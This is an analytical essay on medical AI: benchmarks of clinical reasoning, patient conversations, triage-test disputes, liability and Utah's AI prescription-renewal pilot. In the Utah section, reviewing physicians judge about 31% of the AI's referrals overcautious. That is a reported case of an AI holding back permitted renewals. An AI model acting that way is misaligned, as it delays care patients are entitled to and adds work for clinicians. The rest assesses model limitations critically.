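This comparison is fairer than Microsoft's 2025 comparison because the generalists could use references and the cases were questions that generalists had really asked. But generalists had asked those questions because they wanted a specialist's help, so the study again compares a machine with doctors at the limits of their competence. Busy physicians typing short plans for a study will also leave more unstated than a language model does, and the strict marking penalises that. The models' lead was so large that it is probably real, but the study can't show that the models would manage these patients better than the specialists who answered the original questions.

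### Revising a judgement when new facts arrive

A plan is only as good as the doctor's willingness to change it. When a new test result arrives, the probability of a disease should change according to Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more often the result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. For the patient with a 10% chance of meningitis, the odds are 1 to 9. A reassuring result with a likelihood ratio of 0.3 reduces them to 1 to 30, or about 3%. That is below the 5% threshold, so the doctor should stop the antibiotics. Someone who underestimated the importance of the result, and lowered the probability only to 7%, would continue them.

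Medical schools test this skill with script concordance questions. Each one describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis or treatment, and adds a new fact. The student rates how far the fact should change the judgement, typically on a scale from −2 to +2. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* explains that the score depends on agreement with a panel of experts, because there may be no single right answer. Under the usual scheme, the panel's most popular answer earns one point and other answers earn a fraction of a point in proportion to their support. If ten experts choose +1 and five choose 0, a student gets one point for the first answer and half a point for the second.

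*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the preprint of a study led by Liam McCoy, turned 750 such questions into a benchmark. Nine of its ten question sets had never been released, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers. The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 physicians in training and 300 qualified physicians. GPT-4o scored highest of four models at 63.6%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (58.8%), o1-preview (58.5%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (54.4%). The models matched or beat the students on several sets but fell short of senior trainees and qualified physicians.

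The score for o1-preview is the most surprising, because the model had more than doubled GPT-4's score on Goh's management cases yet did worse than GPT-4o here. A model earns marks on the management cases by identifying everything that might be relevant, whereas a script concordance question supplies the relevant fact and tests how well the model judges its importance. A model could be excellent at the first skill and poor at the second, which a doctor needs when deciding whether to stop a treatment.

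AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test*, a report on the published study, attributes the poor results to overconfidence. In ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy says that advanced models overrate trivial details and fail to revise their conclusions when the facts change. Some of the training meant to make models more helpful has apparently made this worse. Failing to revise would matter for MAI-DxO, whose panel is supposed to update its probabilities after every finding.

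The test is a limited measure of superhuman ability because its answer key, like SDBench's, relies on expert judgment, which can be wrong. If a panel of experts makes the same mistake about the value of a diagnostic test, a model that applies Bayes' rule perfectly will lose marks for disagreeing with them. Researchers could avoid this problem by using questions for which large studies have measured the likelihood ratio.

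The models tested are also old. The published version included more models, such as DeepSeek's, but PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* dates it to 2025, before any of the 2026 models were released. Whether the 2026 models still misjudge how much weight to give new facts is an open question.

### From the first list of diseases to the final plan

Rao and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 vignettes. In each one, a model first chose possible diseases from a list, then tests, then a final diagnosis, then treatment, and received more information at each stage. The models were weakest at the first stage and better at choosing treatment.

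News reports made the weakness sound worse than it was. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* says that the models failed to provide an appropriate list of diseases more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question listed ten diseases and a model had an independent 85% chance of judging each one correctly, it would get the whole list right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fail the other 80%. When the researchers gave partial credit, every model averaged between 81% and 90% across all stages.

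They also devised a score that is meant to reward balanced ability. They plot a model's accuracy at five kinds of task as the corners of a pentagon and measure its area. As a share of the largest possible area, this equals

(a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5,

where each *a* is the accuracy on one task. A model with the same accuracy *a* on every task therefore scores *a*², so an accuracy of 88% becomes 0.77, close to the 0.78 that Grok 4 achieved as the best model. The area spreads the models out more than a simple average does, but it ranks them in almost the same order. A hospital would learn more from the five separate accuracies, which show where a model is weak.

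Rao and colleagues conclude that doctors keep several possibilities open while language models settle on one answer too soon. No physicians took the test, so the data can't establish the claim about doctors. The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning settings off, which probably lowered the scores. The vignettes come from a free online medical manual, so some models may have been trained on the answers, which would have raised their scores.

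The results for emergency patients in the study by Brodeur and colleagues suggest the opposite, since o1's lead was largest at triage. Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the study, took this as evidence that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department", TechSpot reported. But o1 needed only one correct disease on its list, whereas the models in Rao's study had to produce a complete list. A doctor deciding which dangerous diseases to treat immediately needs something closer to the complete list, with a probability for each disease, and neither study scored the models on those probabilities.

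## Getting the story from patients and explaining decisions to them

Estimating how likely a disease is depends on facts that often only the patient can supply. In SDBench, the Gatekeeper supplies them from a complete file. A real patient may forget when a symptom began, misunderstand the question, play down the pain or hide something for fear of the answer. MAI-DxO solved the hand sanitizer case cheaply because it asked about sanitizer and received a truthful reply, but a real patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal might well have denied drinking sanitizer.

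Talking with patients requires a doctor to draw out the history, explain what she has found, and agree on a plan with the patient. SDBench tests only one part of history-taking, choosing which questions to ask.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) measured how much information goes missing when ordinary people consult a language model. The study gave 1,298 British adults everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them to imagine being the patient. Each participant had to choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind that choice. The study randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used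 a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one while talking with a user | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

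The people using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing the level of care.

The figures show roughly where the conversations failed. On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with users. About 26 percentage points were therefore lost while users were describing the problem, and at least another 34 between the model's replies and the user's final answer. Explaining the possibilities thus caused a larger loss than drawing out the history.

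Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts. In 16, the user's opening message left out necessary information, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. Unlike real patients, the participants had a clear written description of the illness, but they still didn't know which parts mattered. Some asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the reply could be. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

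The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant, so users weren't simply ignoring good advice. Users listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, which is barely better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. A doctor would normally explain which possibility is most likely and which is most dangerous.

Another experiment in the study makes Microsoft's use of a model in place of a patient look riskier. GPT-4o played the participants, and these simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios from real people. The Gatekeeper only supplies findings, but it too answers more reliably than a person would.

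The three models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models, which might ask better questions and recover some of the missing history. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but think it is unclear whether people using them would do better. The participants were also healthy volunteers working through cases of common conditions. Real patients would know their own symptoms better but could be frightened or in pain.

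### A triage score that changed with the rules

The rules of a conversation can change a model's score even when the patient's facts stay the same, as a dispute over ChatGPT Health shows. OpenAI launched the product for consumers in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 vignettes, each in 16 versions. For each version, it had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately. It recommended the 24-to-48-hour visit in 33 of 64 answers (52%) about clear emergencies.

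A member of OpenAI's health team replied on X, in a post Kucharski quotes, that the failures came from only two scenarios, about 85% of them from one. The paper's figures confirm this. All 64 answers concerned either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and 28 of the 33 errors were about asthma. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the system never recommended too little urgency in 128 answers. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the system would miss emergencies in general.

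OpenAI also objected that the researchers had barred follow-up questions. When the company reran the test without that rule, the model asked for more information in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases. A doctor would often do the same, but asking a question doesn't by itself make the patient safe. A person whose inhaler has failed four times may be too breathless to keep typing, or may take a question to mean there is no hurry. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a more recent triage benchmark, asking for missing information can be the expected answer, but the model must also give brief safety precautions immediately.

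Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the rules independently in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They first wrote their own asthma case and changed only the form of the answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 trials when it had to reply with a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the letter trials and all 25 of the free-text ones, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

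That seemed to support OpenAI, but the result reversed when they used the original 60 vignettes. They ran six models, not including ChatGPT Health itself, and had a physician check that the rewritten messages kept the same facts:

| Message | Form of answer | Within the accepted range, all vignettes | Too little urgency, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One of four levels | 81.8% | 17% |
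| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four levels | 84.4% | 21% |

Free-text answers did worst, largely because the scale has no same-day option. Every free-text answer that counted as too slow told the patient to see someone the same day, and the graders placed those answers in the 24-to-48-hour category. Sixty percent of the free-text answers also made the advice depend on something the patient was to check or report. Fraile Navarro and colleagues sent only one message per case, so they couldn't see what the models would have recommended after a reply. OpenAI's figure counts the questions the model asked, so it also doesn't show how many patients the model would have sent to the right place.

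The dispute leaves the real rate of missed emergencies unknown, but Ramaswamy and colleagues also found faults in ChatGPT Health that don't depend on the two emergency scenarios. In vignettes where two levels of care were acceptable, the recommendation was more likely to change when a remark was added, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. Patients who play down their symptoms often repeat such remarks. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 answers to a man who had thought about taking pills, but in none of the 16 when his message also included normal test results.

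Newer models still make some of these errors on written questions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, GPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

A benchmark that doesn't allow questions may make a system look worse than it would be in use. SDBench could make a system look better than it would be, because it allows unlimited questions and gives a usable answer to each.

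### AMIE's consultations with actors

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios in which they had to get the history from the patient. Trained actors played the patients and consulted both AMIE and a physician by text chat, without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy and communication.

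AMIE could have been more accurate because it asked better questions or because it made better use of the answers. To find out, Tu and colleagues had AMIE diagnose from transcripts of the physicians' consultations. It did about as well as it had from its own conversations, and better than the physicians. They conclude that AMIE was about equal to the physicians at gathering information and better at interpreting it. Microsoft could run the same check by giving its base model the physicians' SDBench transcripts. If the model then solved most of the cases, its advantage would be mainly in interpretation, and the physicians' choice of questions would matter less than their low score suggests.

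AMIE's parity with physicians at gathering information may not carry over to a clinic. Actors playing patients know what is wrong with their characters and have no personal reason to hide it. In tests with simulated patients of varying personalities and backgrounds, AMIE diagnosed less accurately when the patient had low English literacy. Only ten of the scenarios focused mainly on patients with no new worrying diagnosis, although much of a family doctor's work is ruling out disease.

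Text chat also put the physicians at a disadvantage. They had two practice sessions but no formal training in it, and they couldn't hear a patient's voice or see that someone was close to tears. The comparison was fair in that both sides used the same medium, but people normally use chatbots by text and seldom consult doctors that way.

### Real patients in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults described their problem to AMIE by text before an urgent care appointment. AMIE suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinician who saw the patient received the transcript and a summary. A physician watched every chat live and could interrupt, but never had to stop a chat for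 safety reasons.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, and its first choice was right for 56%. Physicians who compared AMIE's work with the clinicians' without knowing which was which found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

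AMIE therefore didn't repeat its clear win over physicians from the actor study. This comparison was harder for AMIE, which had only the chat. The clinicians now worked in their usual way and could examine the patient, read the medical record and, in most cases, see what AMIE had already learned. Matching them on several measures from a text conversation is a good result.

The patients were an easier group than a clinic's full list. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies, mental health complaints, people whose main language wasn't English and anyone without a computer. Two people had to leave during the chat because their real concerns, a pregnancy and a mental health issue, differed from the reasons recorded for their visits. A system working only from those recorded reasons would have started with the wrong problem.

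Patients may sometimes tell a machine things they wouldn't tell a doctor. The AMIE study cites earlier interviews in which some patients trusted a chatbot more because it didn't judge them. In the study itself, patients described AMIE as less intimidating than a clinic, and clinicians reported that patients arrived with a clearer account of their illness. But the study had no control group, so it can't show whether patients disclosed more to AMIE than they would have to a nurse or on a form.

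### What an empathy rating measures

High ratings for empathy, often taken as evidence that a system communicates well, may partly measure how much it wrote. AMIE's replies to the actors were much longer than the physicians', and Tu and colleagues suggest that length and structure may have given the impression of more time and care. The ratings still matter, since a patient who feels dismissed may not come back.

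Ratings also depend on who gives them. In Boston, physicians who read the conversations afterwards rated AMIE higher than the patients did on all four qualities that both groups scored, including empathy. The patients' ratings were also lower than those from actors in earlier studies. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy, though most would still have been happy to use it again.

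A language model can express more sympathy than a clinician and still be worse at interviewing patients. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric clinic, the best language models scored 2.16 for expressed empathy and human experts scored 1.22. On interviewing, the experts scored 4.25 and the models 3.72, because the experts gathered information more efficiently and with a clearer purpose. Experienced clinicians are unlikely to be as unfeeling as their empathy score suggests. The measure probably rewards explicit statements of sympathy, which a model can add to every reply.

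A better test of an explanation is what the patient understands afterwards. Doctors sometimes check this by asking patients to repeat the plan in their own words, a method known as teach-back. Bean and colleagues did something similar by scoring the conclusions people reached after a conversation, while the AMIE studies measured how people judged the conversation. A trial that measured both could show whether patients understand more after conversations they rate highly.

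Such a trial should also check how patients interpret confidence. One of Bean's participants explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In Boston, AMIE's confidence rose during a conversation whether or not its final list was right. A patient who relied on how confident it seemed could be reassured without good reason.

### A plan the patient accepts

A patient who fully understands the diagnosis may still not want the treatment most doctors would recommend. Microsoft's Eric Horvitz points out that patients' goals and refusals must shape the plan. Those goals affect which plan is best, so a doctor can't just choose one and then explain it kindly.

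Suppose an elderly man with kidney failure can expect to live six months without dialysis and ten with it, but dialysis and recovery would take up three days of every week. (The figures are invented.) Treatment would leave him 10 × 4/7, or about 5.7, months of free days, slightly less than the six he would have without it. If he cares most about time at home, declining dialysis is reasonable. If he wants to live to see a grandchild born in eight months, he should probably accept it. His diagnosis, prognosis and test results are the same in both cases, so a system couldn't choose for him without asking what he wants.

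Patients must also consent to tests. When MAI-DxO ordered a biopsy for the 63-year-old woman, the Gatekeeper returned a result. A real patient would first need to hear what the biopsy could reveal, how it might injure her and what would happen if she declined. She could then refuse or ask to try something less invasive, and the doctor would have to continue with less information. SDBench could let the simulated patient turn down some tests, though a model might simulate refusals no more realistically than it simulates symptoms.

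The studies of AMIE don't fill this gap. In the Boston study, researchers told AMIE to leave treatment decisions to the clinician. Liévin and colleagues used actors in their treatment study, and an actor who agrees to take a drug doesn't have to swallow it, pay for it or live with its side effects. To test agreement properly, researchers would have to ask real patients before the consultation what they wanted, check whether the plan reflected it, and find out weeks later whether they had followed the plan and whether they regretted it.

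## Who answers for a diagnosis made by a machine

A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis can ask her doctor to explain it. The doctor made the decision and had to write the reasons in the patient's record. If the explanation doesn't satisfy her, she can complain to the licensing board, which can take away the doctor's licence, or she can sue, and an insurer usually pays if she wins. The doctor also normally sees her again and so has a chance to notice the mistake. Together, these make up accountability in medicine.

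SDBench measures none of them. MAI-DxO's transcripts do contain reasons for its choices, but a player who gave no reasons would get the same score. Before a hospital could rely on such a system, somebody would have to supply what the score leaves out:

| What a physician provides | Who could provide it for a machine |
|---|---|
| A licensed decision | A regulator, if the law allowed it to license software |
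| Recorded reasons | The developer, by logging each step |
| Answers to questions | The developer in part, though a model's explanation may not match what produced its answer |
| Insurance | The developer or the hospital |
| Somebody to sue | The developer or the hospital, since software can't be a defendant |
| A career that a board can end | Nobody, though a regulator could withdraw the product |
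| Follow-up | The hospital or clinic |

Withdrawing a product is in one way a stronger sanction than revoking a doctor's license, because it removes every copy at once. But software can't respond to the threat of withdrawal, so the threat can only make the company more careful.

### How to check a machine that is usually right

Microsoft's answer is to keep a physician in charge. According to Shibu (2025), in *Microsoft Claims Its AI Is Better Than Doctors at Diagnosing Patients*, Suleyman said, "You definitely still need your physician," and also said that the tool needs human doctors to hold it accountable.

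Correcting a diagnostic tool's errors is hard for a physician who is less accurate than the tool. On the CPC cases in 2026, the system scored 83% and generalists with references scored 36%. If their errors were independent, then in 100 such cases only the physician would be right in about 6, and only the machine in about 53. A physician who overruled the machine at every disagreement would correct about 6 diagnoses and spoil about 53. One who never overruled it would add nothing, so the physician can improve on the machine only by knowing when to distrust it.

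People don't always need to be better than a system at diagnosis to hold it to account, though, just as an accident investigator needn't fly better than the pilot. A physician can notice that the system used another patient's blood results, or that the patient never had the symptom in the notes. She can also test a diagnosis she wouldn't have thought of, for example by sending a biopsy to a laboratory. Over hundreds of patients, a hospital can count how often the system was right and which groups it failed. These checks don't help much when a physician disagrees with the machine and has to act before the test result arrives.

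### Two mistakes by the same physician

Suppose a man comes to an American emergency department with chest pain, and a system like MAI-DxO diagnoses a torn aorta. The physician thinks the man has strained a muscle and sends him home without a scan, and he dies of the tear that night.

His family could sue the physician for malpractice. They would have to show that she fell below the standard of care and that this caused his death. The machine's correct answer doesn't prove that she fell below the standard, because the court would ask what a reasonable physician with the same findings and the same warning would have done. For a disease this deadly, a reasonable physician would probably have ordered a scan, and the stored warning would be strong evidence for the family. A note explaining why the physician rejected it would help her defence. The developer would face little liability because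 its system gave good advice.

A week later, a woman arrives with similar pain. The system diagnoses acid reflux and the physician agrees, but this time the aorta is torn. The physician is again the most likely defendant. According to MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk*, malpractice law treats the physician as "the final decision-maker, regardless of algorithmic input". She may not have been negligent if the findings would have misled any careful physician, but if they should have made her doubt the diagnosis, the machine's advice is no excuse.

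The woman could also sue the hospital, either as the physician's employer or for choosing the tool carelessly. She could also sue the developer for selling a defective product, but the outcome would be hard to predict. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is still unsettled whether a company whose AI renews prescriptions bears the responsibility of the doctor who would otherwise sign them. She says this is mainly because hardly anyone has brought such a claim to court.

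Physicians therefore risk blame both for ignoring a machine and for following it. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, calls this "a balancing act" in an October 2025 article in Medical Economics. The article also reports that in May 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence courts but do not bind them, moved its account of malpractice away from customary practice and towards reasonable care. A physician who ignored a good tool might then get less protection from showing that her colleagues ignored it too.

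The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone". A physician who must approve a machine's diagnoses but can't tell which are correct is in that position.

### Rules for diagnostic software

American law exempts some diagnostic software from regulation, but only if a professional can check it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, traces the exemption to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed certain software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must give its advice to a health professional. That professional must also be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so that she doesn't have to rely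 primarily on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026. It will now ease enforcement for certain software that gives a professional a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The change matters for MAI-DxO, which ends each case with one diagnosis. Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), sees no fundamental deregulation because the FDA kept many of its existing policies. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency sought no public comment and that its commissioner presented the change as promoting AI innovation, although the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

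A version of MAI-DxO that read only text, advised physicians and displayed its reasoning might therefore be exempt from device regulation, depending on the details of the product. The exemption wouldn't apply if Microsoft had it read scans or offered its diagnoses directly to patients through the Copilot assistant. The condition about independent review is hardest to meet in the cases where the machine most outperforms physicians, because a generalist who would have missed the disease may be unable to fault a persuasive explanation.

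The European Union regulates more of this software. Under its Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. As adopted, the AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, treats AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk. It requires their makers to keep logs and design for human oversight, which includes alerting users to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, but these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. A 2024 EU directive makes clear that software is a product for liability purposes, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under that directive, the woman with the torn aorta would have a clearer way to bring a claim against the developer.

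### Automated prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing how far a state can reduce the physician's role. Its pilot with Doctronic, a health technology startup, lets an AI system renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The software checks a national record of dispensed medicines, then asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

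The contract is publicly available as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), although the parties signed it in October 2025. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to a year. The state's licensing division promises not to act against the AI for practising without a licence, or against a physician whose only role in a prescription renewal is to put her name to it, without ever dealing with the patient. Doctronic doesn't have to keep the medical record that Utah requires of other telehealth providers, but it has promised to log every decision. Patients keep their right to sue.

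Physicians must check renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals reach the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check afterwards, and then they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Fortune (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describe a stricter rule of 250 advance reviews for each class of drug. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so that rule would require at least 2,250 advance reviews.

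Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance covering the AI, though the contract doesn't require it. But liability insurance normally pays only what the insured company owes, and Doctronic's terms of service would have reduced that to almost nothing. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah office objects to a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Another clause limited each claim to the greater of $200 or six months of fees, which at $4 a renewal would nearly always be $200. The office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the limit for renewals. A later State of Utah presentation lists updated terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements.

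The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April 2026 the board recommended suspending the pilot immediately, arguing that a clinician must reassess the dose, side effects and interactions at each refill (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and the state declined to suspend the pilot. A few weeks later, the office accepted part of the medical criticism and proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and requiring patients on certain blood thinners to see a physician at about 90 days.

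TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

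About 6.5% of all requests (9% of 72%) were therefore renewals that the AI would have approved and a physician would have held back. Once review takes place after the AI issues a renewal, these prescriptions will reach the pharmacy before a physician can hold them back. Some of the disagreement is probably ordinary variation, since reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, according to the state's presentation. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the update *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's own analysis rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor-to-moderate at most. However, TechTarget gives no case counts, and agreement with a physician doesn't show that patients did well.

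These results come from a period when physicians checked the AI's decisions in advance. They don't show how well patients would fare, or how easily they could get redress, once physicians stop checking. Federal regulators may not replace that check. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

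Utah's AI pilots are moving closer to diagnosis. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more that the state announced on 5 October 2026. In one, software uses a questionnaire to assign diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems and drafts exercise plans, which physical therapists review at first. Another lets patients seek prescription treatment for acne. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, whom TechTarget cites, argues that AI tools working like clinicians need common standards for readiness and their own licensing system.

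### Whether accountability belongs in the definition

One view is that accountability is a social arrangement and not part of intelligence, so a machine could be medically superintelligent even in a country that banned it. A surgeon who loses her licence still knows as much medicine as she did before. Similarly, when Utah suspended its licensing rules for Doctronic, the software didn't get better or worse at judging prescriptions.

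The opposing view is that a claim to outperform physicians at medicine must account for everything physicians have to do. Utah's medical board similarly regards refills as clinical decisions rather than paperwork. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy don't discuss definitions in *AI vs doctors*, but they want clinicians to keep the central role and regulators to police how companies market medical AI. They worry that people can mistake a claim about test cases for a claim about doctors' work.

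The first view is right about licences, insurance and lawsuits, because institutions decide who can be licensed, insured or sued, whatever the machine can do. But some of a physician's duties require ability. She has to give a true account of her reasons, admit when an earlier diagnosis was wrong, and notice when a patient who should have returned hasn't. A machine that couldn't do these things would be worse at medicine under any legal system.

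Researchers could test some of these abilities. They could show a system its earlier diagnosis alongside a new result that contradicts it, and record whether it reports the error to the physician without being asked. They could also change a fact that the system cited as decisive and see whether its diagnosis changes. A definition of medical superintelligence should include abilities like these but not a licence, though a claim of superhuman diagnosis alone requires neither.
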